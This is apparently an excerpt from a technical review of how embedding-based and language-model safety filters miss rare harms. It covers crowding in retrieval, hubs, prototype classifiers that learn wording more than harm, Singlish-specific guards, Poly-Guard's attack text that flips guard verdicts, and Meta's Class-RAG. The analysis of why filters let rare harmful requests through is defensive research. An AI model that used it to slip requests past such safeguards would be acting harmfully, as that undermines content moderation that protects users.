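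The researchers trained DPR further on up to 8,000 questions of one type, none of which shared any words with the facts in the test. Surprisingly, accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, almost level with BM25, even though this training had not included the names in the test. DPR apparently needed to learn how to tell names apart in this kind of question rather than learn each name.

Most of the improvement came from training the passage model, which gave 72.8% on its own, compared with 45.4% for training only the question model. Passages that answered birthplace questions were close together in the embedding space before the extra training and more spread out afterwards. If filters behave the same way, a better embedding of the incoming request won't help much while the stored examples' vectors remain close together.

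But the improvement was mostly limited to questions about birthplaces. After the training, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%, and the average over all of EntityQuestions reached only 56.2%.

Keyword search also has a popularity bias when names are ambiguous. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, tested retrieval systems on questions about people who share a name, such as Abe Lincoln the president and Abe Lincoln the trombonist. TF-IDF, a keyword method similar to BM25, put the right article first for 28.2% of questions about the best-known person with a name and for 7.3% of questions about the others. For DPR, the figures were 19.6% and 7.9%. Even Bootleg, a system that first works out which person a name refers to, fell from 77.1% for the best-known people to 59.1% for the others.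 This matters for harmful slang because many street names for drugs are ordinary words with a far more common innocent meaning.

### What newer embedding models changed

By 2025, the average gap between embedding models and BM25 on EntityQuestions had closed. In *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025) measured 72.4% for the embedding model e5-base, 71.0% for bge-base and 71.2% for BM25. On Natural Questions, both embedding models beat BM25 by more than 20 points.

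The averages obscure the results for rare names. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the results by how frequent the entity in the question is. The table gives the share of PopQA questions for which the answer appeared in the first ten passages. PopQA is another set of questions about Wikipedia entities.

| | Frequency 10–100 | 100–10,000 | Over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 | 46.2 | 53.8 |
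| Contriever | 52.3 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
| BGE | 53.9 | 57.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemma | 53.8 | 66.9 | 88.7 |
| NV-Embed | 55.0 | 63.5 | 89.9 |

From Contriever (2021) to NV-Embed (2024), accuracy rose by 9.9 points on common names but only 2.7 on rare ones, so the gap grew from 27.7 points to 34.9. On EntityQuestions, it grew from 14.4 points to 23.1. The newer models are more accurate on both common and rare names, but more biased toward common ones. On the rarest names in EntityQuestions, NV-Embed and Gemma are about level with BM25 in the first ten results and slightly behind it in the first twenty.

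Training can make embeddings better at rare names. Zhang and colleagues trained Contriever on 22,000 generated questions about rare entities, leaving out the facts that PopQA tests. Its accuracy on PopQA's rare names rose from 52.3% to 74.5%, well above BM25. They had selected questions that a second model could reconstruct from their embeddings, on the theory that these are easier to learn. Training on randomly selected questions still raised accuracy to 66.8%, so most of the gain came simply from training on rare names. The trained model still did poorly on unusual spellings, and sending those questions to BM25 instead improved the results further.

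Yamada and colleagues gave the retriever a dictionary of names. When a text contains a name from the dictionary, the system looks up a stored vector for it, computed from Wikipedia passages that mention the name, and mixes this into the text's embedding. This raised the accuracy of a DPR model on EntityQuestions from 56.8% to 69.4%. With random vectors in place of the Wikipedia-based ones, accuracy still reached 64.9%, so nearly two thirds of the gain came from giving each name a consistent marker, which is roughly what keyword search does. New names can be added to the dictionary without retraining, which is useful for a filter that has to keep up with new drugs, but someone has to notice each new name first.

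*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers on questions paired with two sentences that differed only in the answer, one giving the standard answer and the other an alternative of the same type. It also measured how strongly each model associated the standard answer with the question. In all eight, a stronger association correlated with a larger advantage for the sentence containing the standard answer. The correlation was 0.21 for DPR, 0.52 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding, a 2025 model, and 0.47 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

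These correlations are moderate and come from short template sentences with one-token answers, and familiarity to a model is not quite the same as frequency. Still, they give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as embedding models get bigger. An analyst who searches a case library for "chemicals used in home-made explosives" may mostly get the famous ones.

### The arithmetic of crowding

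A rare item can also be outranked even when its embedding is good, because too many other items lie nearby. Ashrafi and Roth (2026) offer a simple model of this in *The Crowded Embedding Space*.

Suppose a request has one matching item in the collection, at distance ε. The match comes first unless some other item is closer, which means inside a ball of radius ε around the request. If there are *M* other items and each falls inside the ball with a small probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>, or approximately e<sup>−*Mp*</sup>. Ashrafi and Roth write the expected number *Mp* as λ*V*, where λ is the density of other items around the request and *V* is the volume of the ball:

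$$P(\text{success}) \approx e^{-\lambda V}$$

The match ranks first 90% of the time when the expected number of closer competitors is 0.1, 37% when it is one, and 5% when it is three. Doubling the expected number squares the probability, so 90% becomes 81%, and doubling it again gives 66%.

Only documents near the request can crowd out the match. A million recipes won't affect a search for nerve agents, but a few thousand pharmacology exam questions might. The distance to the match, ε, also matters a lot, because the volume of a ball with that radius in *d* dimensions is proportional to ε<sup>*d*</sup>. In 20 dimensions, bringing the match 10% closer shrinks the volume by 88%, which is enough to offset an eightfold increase in nearby competitors. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but they tend to cluster in a small part of the space, so they behave as if they had fewer.

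Most systems look at more than one result. Let *L* be the length of the list and *I* the share of the common items that lie closer to the request than the match does. With *N* common items, the expected number of closer ones is *NI*. The match makes the list if fewer than *L* of them are closer, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability:

$$P(\text{on the list}) = \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \frac{e^{-NI}(NI)^k}{k!}$$

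For a list of ten and *I* = 0.001, the match makes the list 97% of the time with 5,000 common items, 46% with 10,000 and 0.5% with 20,000. The steep part of the fall is around the point where *NI* equals *L*. Ashrafi and Roth define the critical number of common items as

$$N_c = \frac{L}{I_{\min}}$$

where *I*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest value of *I* for any request about the rare subject. Beyond *N<sub>c</sub>*, even the best-placed rare request expects at least *L* closer competitors, and most rare requests will have run into trouble earlier. A longer list postpones the fall but also makes it steeper.

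The formula assumes that items are scattered independently, whereas real documents come in clusters. Ashrafi and Roth's simulation is little evidence about the effect of clustering, because its clustered version also had 72 times as much interference. In the unclustered version, each item had a 0.00005 chance of interfering with the rare request. In the clustered version, 30% of clusters were near the request, and each item in them had a 0.012 chance. The chance for the rest was negligible, so the average was 0.0036. Ashrafi and Roth conclude that clustering makes things much worse because the critical number dropped from about 200,000 to about 5,000, but the extra interference explains the drop, since it would put the critical number at about 2,800 even without clustering.

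### Otters, film noir and 200,000 questions

The experiments on real data are more convincing. Ashrafi and Roth took a small group of rare items, added more and more similar common ones, and measured how often the first result for a query about the rare group was correct. They tested small, widely used embedding models without changing them.

| Data | Rare group | Competitors added | Right first result |
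|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 100 pairs of duplicate questions | about 200,000 questions | below 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 photos of otters | about 12,000 photos of other mammals | below 30% |
| Film plots | 50 film noirs | about 2,000 action, thriller and crime plots | below 20% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 100 posts on Mac hardware | 15,000 posts on other topics | about 20% |

All four started near 100%. This was inevitable for the otters and the film noirs, since an otter's nearest neighbour in a collection of only otters must be another otter. The final figures are also much better than chance, because otters made up only about 0.4% of the final photo collection. The experiments are valuable because the queries and the rare items never changed, so the decline must come from the added competitors rather than from harder queries or items. Lu and colleagues' experiment with Xiaohongshu's case library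 had the same strength.

Ashrafi and Roth describe these declines as catastrophic collapses at a threshold, but the Quora result looks gradual. If accuracy is 60% with 200,000 competitors, the simple exponential formula predicts 94% with 25,000, and measured accuracy was still high at that size. A sharp threshold requires a long list of results, and these figures cover only the first result, though Ashrafi and Roth found that looking at the first ten helped only modestly.

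Some of the results counted as wrong may also have been acceptable. Quora's data probably contains unlabelled duplicates, and the experiment excluded only exact copies of the right answers. Similarly, a gloomy detective story labelled "crime" may still suit somebody who wants film noir.

Crowding also affects common subjects, but it does less harm there. Ashrafi and Roth point out that when a search misses the exact document, a person asking about a popular subject will probably get another document on the same subject, while a person with a rare interest gets one about something else.

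A natural remedy is to retrieve a long list and let a more careful model re-rank it. Ashrafi and Roth tried this on 20 Newsgroups with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and a document together instead of comparing two embeddings. Longer lists would have helped a perfect re-ranker, but the cross-encoder stopped improving, or got worse, once the list had more than about 100 entries, apparently because the extra entries were so similar to the right one. It was trained to match search queries with passages, which is different from matching newsgroup posts by topic, and a large language model might well do better. Still, retrieving more examples for a judge carries some risk.

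### Drift under feedback

Ashrafi and Roth also simulated a system that moves its stored embeddings in response to queries. It began with 50 film noir plots and 500 crime plots in two well-separated clusters, and 98% of the queries were about crime. After each query, every plot similar enough to it moved slightly closer to it. For about 1,500 steps, the first result was still correct for more than 80% of noir queries, although the clusters kept moving closer together. Accuracy then fell below 10% within 500 steps, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have had little warning.

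Their theory describes where such a system ends up when feedback is much stronger than random noise:

$$\rho_D^*(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{C}\ln\frac{\rho_G(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here ρ<sub>*G*</sub>(*x*) is how often people ask about subject *x*, ρ<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) is the final density of stored items on that subject, *C* is a constant that reflects the system's capacity, and τ is a cut-off. A subject that people ask about less often than τ ends up with no stored items.

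There are good reasons to doubt that real systems behave this way. In the simulation, queries only pull items closer, but standard retriever training also pushes wrong matches apart. Sciavolino and colleagues' extra training spread the passages out. The two halves of the paper also rest on opposite assumptions, since the theory counts a search as a success if any stored item lies near the query, while the crowding formula treats nearby items as competitors. The risk applies only to filters that keep retraining the embedding model on their own traffic.

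Ashrafi and Roth acknowledge that they assume one right document per query and, for the drift, an effectively infinite collection. Having several right documents would delay the decline but not prevent it. They recommend restricting a search to the relevant category before comparing embeddings, but leave tests of other remedies to future work.

### Hubs and items that never come up

Crowding depends on which items surround a particular request. Some items, called hubs, turn up in the results for a great many requests, and others, called antihubs, never turn up at all. To measure this, researchers count the number of lists of *k* nearest neighbours on which each item *x* appears, *N<sub>k</sub>*(*x*), and compute the skewness of these counts:

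$$S = \frac{E\left[(N_k-\mu)^3\right]}{\sigma^3}$$

where μ is the mean of the counts and σ their standard deviation. A high value means that a few items take a large share of the places.

Hubs arise because distances become less informative in many dimensions. *Down with the Hierarchy* (Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman, 2025) explains that the typical distance between two random vectors grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, while the spread of the distances stays about the same. Going from 10 to 1,000 dimensions makes the typical distance ten times as large, so the relative difference between near and far shrinks to about a tenth. An item slightly closer to the centre of the data is then slightly closer to everything, which can be enough to put it on many nearest-neighbour lists.

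*scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) notes that hubs can spread their labels too widely while the information in antihubs goes unused. In a filter, a harmless example that is a hub would count toward labelling barely related requests as harmless. A harmful example would cause false alarms if it were a hub and have almost no effect if it were an antihub.

How common this is depends on the system. Munyampirwa and colleagues measured how often searches visited each item. In high-dimensional data, the visits were strongly skewed with ordinary (Euclidean) distance but not dramatically skewed with cosine distance, even at 1,536 dimensions. This is reassuring because most filters use cosine similarity. In *HypRAG*, Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 passages and kept the top ten results for each. With a conventional embedding model, 74.3% of the passages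 never appeared in those results.

Many passages would have been left out under any method. The search results had only 69,800 places in total, so at least 30% of the passages had to be left out, and filling the places at random would have left out about 50%. The actual share was still considerably higher, and it depended heavily on how word vectors were combined into a passage vector. Under Madhu and colleagues' own method, 61.6% of the passages never appeared, compared with 97.45% under another common method.

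Taghavi and colleagues measured the same problem for one item at a time. They placed an item among 799 others with no direct link to the query, searched with something related to the item, and checked whether it made the top 50. Contriever succeeded about 11% of the time on average, compared with 6% for a random order. The test was hard because many of the relations were loose, such as that between a church and its architectural style. When they added background text to documents about items with low predicted scores, search results improved with all eight retrievers they tried. An operator could similarly add a few sentences of explanation to a terse library entry.

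In a safety filter, an example of a very rare harm should go unused until someone makes that kind of request. Counting how often entries appear in ordinary traffic therefore can't distinguish an entry the filter is unable to find from one that nobody has needed yet. The operator would have to write new requests of that kind and see whether the filter retrieves the entry. It makes sense to run this check before trying techniques for reducing hubs.

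Approximate search adds some uncertainty. Large collections often use a graph in which the search hops from item to item. Ashrafi and Roth argue that hubs divert these hops towards common subjects, while Munyampirwa and colleagues found that hubs help searches reach the right area quickly. Most filters can avoid the issue by comparing each request with every stored case. For 40,000 cases at 384 numbers each, this takes about 15 million multiplications, which is trivial for a modern computer.

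### When crowding hides a harm

Search is harder than filtering in one respect, because a search engine has to find the right document while a filter only needs the right label. If a request about an obscure poison lands among stored requests about famous poisons, the search fails, but the filter still labels it harmful. The results above therefore overstate the danger to filters, since crowding lets a harmful request through only if the items around it are harmless.

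This could happen where a rare harmful topic is close to a large harmless one, such as toxicology coursework or home security advice. Suppose someone asks how to extract a little-known plant toxin. The ten nearest entries in the library are three harmful requests about that toxin, at similarity 0.85, and seven harmless questions from toxicology students, at 0.75.

A simple majority vote passes the request by seven to three. kNNGuard's weighting, which gives closer neighbours more influence, also passes it if the cut-off is one half. The harmful entries get a weight of 6.67 each and the harmless ones get 4, for a score of 20/48, or 0.42. A filter that uses the highest similarity to any harmful entry, with a cut-off of 0.8, flags the request regardless of the number of harmless entries.

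A filter could give a language-model judge the five nearest harmful entries and the five nearest harmless ones, as Meta's Class-RAG filter does. In this example the judge would receive all three matches, but it would also receive them in a single list of the ten nearest entries. Retrieving the two groups separately helps when the ten nearest entries are all harmless.

| Rule | Other harms surround the match | Harmless entries outnumber it | Harmless entries push it off the list |
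|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| Highest similarity to a harmful entry | Flags | Flags | Flags if the match is above the cut-off |
| Judge with one mixed list | Probably flags | Sees the match | Sees only harmless entries |
| Judge with separate lists | Probably flags | Sees the match | Sees the match |

The highest-similarity rule has a popularity bias of its own. Suppose each stored example has a 20% chance of being similar enough to a new request of the same kind, and that the examples are independent. The rule then catches a kind of harm with 20 examples 1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup> of the time, or 99%, and a kind with two examples 36% of the time. The difference comes entirely from the number of examples, since each example is equally likely to match in both cases.

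False alarms make this worse. Every harmful entry has some chance of resembling an innocent request. If a library of 1,000 entries causes false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic, a similar library of 10,000 would do so on almost 10%, and the operator would have to raise the cut-off. If that halves each relevant entry's chance of matching a harmful request from 20% to 10%, recall drops from 99% to 88% for the common kind and from 36% to 19% for the rare kind. Adding entries for common harms can therefore reduce detection of rare ones, even under a rule that is immune to crowding.

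Crowding by entries on other harms can also cause errors. Some filters match their response to the type of harm, for example by offering a helpline number after a request about self-harm, and they may choose the wrong response. A judge may also classify a request as safe because it resembles none of the harmful examples retrieved. Separate lists don't prevent this, because entries on common drugs can fill all five places for harmful examples and leave out the only entry on a rare drug.

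## Classifiers trained on embeddings

Most classifiers trained on embeddings do not keep a library of examples, so common examples cannot displace a rare one from a list of neighbours. These classifiers learn a pattern mostly from common harms, and they catch a rare harm only if it also fits that pattern.

### A few hundred weights

Reflex-Guard, the chatbot filter with embeddings of 384 numbers, is a typical small classifier. Ahmed and colleagues trained seven versions of it on the same embeddings. They took 13,000 harmful examples from a collection of 160,583 harmful prompts written to test Anthropic's models, and 13,000 harmless ones from a set of everyday tasks. They report that the harmful sample still included broad categories such as violence and self-harm, but narrower kinds of harm may be missing. If the selection was random, a kind of harm with 12 prompts in the full collection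 would have about one in the sample on average, and a 36% chance of having none.

The simple weighted sum caught 94.7% of the harmful test prompts, close to the 95.9% caught by the most accurate version, which combines many small decision trees. A single direction in the embedding space therefore separates most of these harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Another version, which keeps its examples and takes a vote among the five nearest, caught only 86.0%. With five equal votes, its estimated probability of harm can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. The threshold of 0.25 requires two harmful neighbours, so a lone example of a rare harm could never trigger a block.

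The test prompts probably resembled the training data. Ahmed and colleagues describe a test set of 2,568 harmful prompts from other sources and 2,000 harmless ones, which would make it 56% harmful. But the accuracy, precision and recall they report better fit a test set that was half harmful, and they call these results "in-distribution". The best version's precision and recall also imply that it flagged about 5% of harmless prompts at the threshold of 0.25. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce false alarms, so their report of none among 2,000 harmless prompts at 0.03 is doubtful. They do not report recall by kind of harm.

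### Two averages

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, built a filter that needs no separate embedding model. When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). The filter uses the last token's vector as an embedding of the whole prompt. In training, it averages these vectors over all harmful prompts and over all harmless ones, which gives two averages, or prototypes, per layer. For a new prompt with vector *h*, it computes the distance to each average μ<sub>c</sub>:

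$$d(h,\mu_c) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences in directions where the training vectors vary a lot, as measured by the matrix Σ. The classifier converts each layer's two distances into a probability of harm, then classifies the input using a weighted sum over the most informative layers.

An average gives each kind of harm a weight equal to its share of the examples. If kind *k* makes up a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of the harmful examples and has the average vector *m<sub>k</sub>*, then

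$$\mu_{harm} = \sum_k p_k\, m_k$$

In a two-dimensional example, harmless prompts centre on (0, 0), a common harm on (4, 0) and a rare harm on (0, 4). If the rare harm makes up 5% of the harmful examples, the harmful average is (3.8, 0.2), very close to the centre of the common harm. A typical request for the rare harm is 5.4 from that average but only 4 from the harmless average, so the filter passes it.

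With ordinary distance, the filter flags the rare harm only if it makes up more than 29% of the harmful examples, no matter how many examples of it there are. With 1,000 examples of the rare harm and 19,000 of the common one, the filter doesn't flag the rare harm, whereas a filter that uses the highest similarity would have 1,000 chances of a match.

Mahalanobis distance helps because harmful examples vary a lot along the line between the two kinds, so distance along that line is given less weight. The table assumes that each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction and that half the training prompts are harmless.

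| Distance | Rare harm's share | To harmful average | To harmless average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 2.8 | 4.0 | Flags |
| Ordinary | 5% | 5.4 | 4.0 | Passes |
| Mahalanobis | 5% | 5.3 | 6.3 | Flags |
| Mahalanobis | 1% | 8.8 | 7.2 | Passes |

The bias would disappear if harmful requests had enough in common. Suppose both harms also lie 4 units along a third axis that represents general harmfulness, while harmless prompts stay at 0. The rare request is then closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one, even with ordinary distance and however small its share. Whether filters of this kind avoid the bias therefore depends on whether real embeddings contain such an axis and whether training finds it.

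On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, switching from ordinary to Mahalanobis distance raised the filter's average F1 over eight test sets from 83.7 to 88.3. With only 1,000 training examples, the filter still scored 86.2.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also report the share of test prompts in each category that the filter misjudged with all four language models they examined. It was zero for violence, cyberattacks and hate speech, 24% for social stereotypes, 20% for "others" and 19% for sexual content. The figure for "others" fits popularity bias if that category collects the rare kinds of prompts. But sexual content is not an obscure subject, and they note that the weak categories often contain subtle cases on which people disagree. They don't report how many training examples each category had.

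### Learning the wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that such classifiers learn how harmful prompts are usually written, not what makes them harmful. They trained classifiers on the internal vectors of seven language models, using one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets, but they caught only between 0% and 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a harmful set not used in training. Using larger language models did not improve the results.

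Three further experiments support their explanation. In one, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well on the familiar data, with 84% to 100% accuracy.

In another experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept the sentence structure, so that a request for bomb-making instructions became one about bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests, the classifiers correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

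In the remaining experiment, the classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

That is good evidence about these particular classifiers, but their training data made the mistake likely. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections with different styles, so the classifiers could tell them apart by wording alone. Reflex-Guard's training data has the same weakness.

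Training on other data gives very different results. The table compares filters built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the filter with two averages, and Wang and colleagues tested a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. For the filter with two averages, recall is calculated from the published F1, because HarmBench contains only harmful prompts and so precision is 100%.

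| Filter | Training data | Recall on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Two averages | WildGuardMix | 99% |
| Two averages | Aegis | 83% |
| Two averages | ToxicChat | 62% |
| Support vector machine | BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca | 29% |
| Support vector machine | ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca | 7.5% |

WildGuardMix contains harmful and harmless prompts in both plain and disguised form, so style is a poor guide to the label. Training data may not explain the whole gap between 99% and 7.5%, because the methods also differ. It does explain the gap between 99% and 62%, where the method and the language model were the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that shallow learning is inherent to this type of classifier, but the 99% result is hard to reconcile with that.

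This evidence suggests which rare harms a classifier will miss, though it doesn't measure rarity directly. In the experiment mentioned earlier that withheld four risk topics from training, the classifier handled three of them well, perhaps because their wording was familiar. A classifier may catch a rare harm phrased like common ones but miss a common harm phrased in an unusual style, which counting examples by subject alone would not reveal.

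### A filter that knows only safe examples

A filter could avoid favouring well-known harms by using no harmful examples. It would average the embeddings of safe texts and flag any text too far from that average. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested this on chatbot responses with four embedding models and found that it barely works.

The reason is geometric. Let μ<sub>s</sub> and μ<sub>u</sub> be the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses. If the score is the cosine similarity to the safe average, safe responses outscore unsafe ones on average by

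$$\Delta = \frac{\|\mu_s\|^2 - \mu_u \cdot \mu_s}{\|\mu_s\|}$$

Safe responses don't necessarily score higher on average than unsafe ones. For example, if the average embedding is (0.8, 0.1) for safe responses and (0.9, −0.1) for unsafe ones, the safe responses score 0.81 on average and the unsafe ones 0.88. Safe examples show where safe responses lie, but not in which direction unsafe responses differ from them.

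Kadadekar measured AUC, the probability that a random safe response scores higher than a random unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Scoring responses by their similarity to the safe average gave an AUC of 0.46 to 0.55 on two datasets with human labels. On a third, labelled by language models, it gave 0.36 to 0.41, so unsafe responses usually looked safer than safe ones. Scoring along the difference between the safe and unsafe averages, μ<sub>s</sub> − μ<sub>u</sub>, raised AUC to 0.59 to 0.74 on the human-labelled datasets and 0.75 to 0.79 on the third. But computing that difference requires unsafe examples, and μ<sub>u</sub> again weights each kind of harm by its share of them.

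An operator might hope to replace the labelled unsafe examples with unlabelled traffic. If a share π of the traffic is unsafe and its safe part resembles the safe examples, its average μ<sub>m</sub> satisfies

$$\mu_s - \mu_m = \pi\,(\mu_s - \mu_u)$$

The direction is right, but the difference shrinks as π falls, and random differences between the two samples soon outweigh it. With unlabelled pools that were 29% to 57% unsafe, AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.71. With 5% unsafe, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.56. When Kadadekar instead used the same number of labelled unsafe responses (80 to 634, depending on the dataset), AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.79. A filter that learns without labels is therefore much less effective when unsafe responses are rare in traffic, and a modest number of labelled examples helps considerably.

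Even the better score would make a poor filter. On one of the human-labelled datasets, with a threshold meant to let through 5% of unsafe responses, it accepted only 15% to 26% of the safe ones. This result covers only cosine similarity to a single average, and other methods that learn from safe examples alone may do better. Kadadekar did not break the results down by category of harm.

The study also shows that a prompt's topic can inflate a classifier's score. On the full version of one dataset, a classifier that saw only the user's prompt predicted whether the response was unsafe with an AUC of up to 0.83. When every prompt had one safe and one unsafe response, the AUC fell to exactly 0.5. A filter that has learned which topics usually accompany harm will do well on popular harmful topics, but that won't help it with topics it has never seen.

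### Harm in Singlish

Singlish, the everyday English creole of Singapore, borrows heavily from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Some of its insults look innocent elsewhere. For example, "ceca", the acronym of a trade agreement with India, is a slur against Indians. This kind of harm is common, but the words Singlish uses for it are rare in international training data.

Foo and Khoo (2024), in *LionGuard*, collected 138,000 comments from Singaporean forums, had three language models label them, and trained a linear classifier on general-purpose embeddings. The classifier, also called LionGuard, caught 81% of unsafe comments, compared with 56% for OpenAI's Moderation API at the time. Its precision was lower, 63% against 74%, so some of the extra recall may reflect a looser threshold. But it also had a higher AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that covers all thresholds),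 0.819 against 0.675. LionGuard had an advantage, since the test labels came from the same language models as its training labels.

Foo and Khoo's figures also allow a rough comparison of frequency and performance.

| Category | Positive labels | LionGuard's AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 7,295 | 0.827 |
| Sexual | 695 | 0.485 |
| Hateful | 537 | 0.480 |
| Violent | 153 | 0.514 |
| Public harm | 147 | 0.491 |
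| Harassment | 101 | 0.413 |
| Self-harm | 82 | 0.507 |

AUPRC is higher for common categories even if a classifier is equally good at all of them, so the high score for toxic comments may not reflect popularity bias. A classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have 86% precision if 7.3% of comments were positive, as with toxic comments, but under 5% if 0.06% were positive, as with self-harm. Among the other six categories, which have from 82 to 695 examples, scores show no clear trend with the number of examples. This is mild evidence against popularity bias in that range. However, the test set held only about 12 cases of self-harm, and the classifiers were trained only on comments on which all three language models agreed, which leaves out many difficult ones.

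LionGuard's successor, *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), gives clearer evidence on whether local data was responsible for the better recall. The same design had an average F1 of 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets, 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, and 81.5 when trained on both. Part of this difference may be due to quantity, since the final training set had 20,333 local comments and only 3,776 public English texts. Still, adding the public data to the local comments raised F1 by only 1.2 points.

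Training on local examples was not enough, though. On RabakBench, a Singaporean test set, LionGuard 2 scored an F1 of 88.1 in Singlish. An updated version of the original LionGuard scored 58.4, below OpenAI's filter at 64.0, although the original had trained on several times as much local text as LionGuard 2. Much of the improvement seems to come from the embedding model. Classifiers trained on LionGuard 2's data with five other embedding models scored between 44.6 and 64.2 in Singlish.

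Embedding models trained on local text don't necessarily solve the problem either. In Foo and Khoo's tests, the same type of classifier reached an AUPRC of only 0.194 with embeddings from SingBERT, which was trained on Singlish text. Further training the embedding models on 500,000 forum comments made hardly any difference.

A classifier can do poorly in a language where its embeddings are weak, as LionGuard 2 did in Tamil. It had almost no training text purely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil, yet it scored between 78 and 88 on the Chinese and Malay versions of RabakBench and only 66.6 on the Tamil version. Every embedding model tested did poorly on Tamil, and adding machine-translated Tamil examples made the results worse. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translations lost some of the toxicity.

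### Do language-model guards do better?

A language-model guard reads the whole text and generates a verdict, so it can draw on much more knowledge than a small classifier. Wang and colleagues asked three of their language models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models recognised 96.5% to 99.5% of the HarmBench prompts. Classifiers trained on the same models' internal vectors caught at most 30.5%, so they had failed to learn how to use knowledge that the models had.

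In tests by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, the filter with two averages outscored purpose-built guards. Its average F1 was 90.5 on its best language model, which has 70 billion parameters, and 90.2 on one with 7 billion. The best guard, WildGuard, scored 88.9, and Meta's LlamaGuard 3 scored 79.6. On RabakBench's Singlish texts, LlamaGuard 3 scored 55.2 before Tan and colleagues trained it on Singaporean examples and 89.8 afterwards. That training took 16 hours on a specialised chip, while an early version of their small classifier reached 85.8 after a minute on an ordinary processor. In Tamil, however, the newer LlamaGuard 4 scored 73.0 without any local training, compared with 66.6 for LionGuard 2.

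The widest comparison is *Poly-Guard*, which tested 19 guards, most of them language models, on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains. LlamaGuard 3 caught 69.8% of the harmful cybersecurity examples but only 7.5% of those about generating computer code. The standard deviation of F1 across risk categories was generally above 10 points.

*Poly-Guard* offers under-representation as an explanation but does not test it against how often each category occurs in the guards' training data. Its own examples can't be used to test it either, because a language model wrote them rule by rule, in pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, so their numbers do not reflect real frequencies.

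LlamaGuard's results on Instagram's rules fit the explanation better. Between the first and fourth versions, F1 rose from 4.5 to 69.2 on misinformation and from 15.1 to 44.0 on platform abuse, two categories that *Poly-Guard* counts as underrepresented, or "long-tail". On hate speech, a common category, F1 fell from 77.7 in the third version to 73.4 in the fourth. Broader training data could produce this pattern, but so could changes to Meta's list of categories or a better underlying model.

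The guards also missed harmful content more often than they raised false alarms. On social media, their average precision was 70.1% and their average recall 47.9%. A guard with those figures would miss 52% of the harmful examples and flag about 20% of the harmless ones, which *Poly-Guard* deliberately made similar to the harmful ones. If a guard gives unfamiliar harms lower scores, it will miss them first when its threshold is set high to avoid false alarms. That risk may be greater for harms that have only recently appeared in live traffic, such as those Sangfor's filter has to handle.

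Another finding in *Poly-Guard* counts against frequency as the main explanation. The paper took examples that five leading guards had all flagged and added text designed to change the guards' verdicts. In categories based on the EU's AI Act, this worked less often on practices the law prohibits, such as subliminal manipulation, than on less strictly regulated ones, such as bias in insurance. WildGuard's verdicts hardly ever changed on the prohibited practices.

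Requests for help with subliminal manipulation are surely uncommon. A severe harm may be easy to recognise because it is clear-cut, or because developers give it more attention than its frequency would justify. A comparison of rare and common harms therefore has to account for severity as well as difficulty. The attack test used only examples that all five guards had already caught, so it can't measure how many severe harms they miss without an attack.

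## Class-RAG: a language-model judge that consults stored examples

A language-model guard can draw on broad knowledge of harm, but retraining it for a new harm takes days or weeks. Meta tried to shorten this by giving the guard a library of examples, which takes minutes or hours to update. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes this filter and tests it on prompts for image generators. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching for relevant material and giving it to a language model before it answers.

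### Two safe examples and two unsafe ones

The filter embeds the incoming prompt, then retrieves the two nearest entries from a library of safe prompts and the two nearest from a library of unsafe ones. Every entry includes a label and a short explanation of it that a larger language model wrote in advance. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 fine-tuned on about 61,000 labelled prompts, reads the four examples and the new prompt. In training it learned to give a verdict first, then name the examples it had relied on and explain why. In use it produces only the first word, and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" is the filter's score.

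Because Class-RAG searches harmless and harmful entries separately, entries on the larger side can't displace the closest matches on the smaller side. But the two harmful entries it retrieves can involve any kind of harm, so two entries about common drugs can displace the only entry about a rare one.

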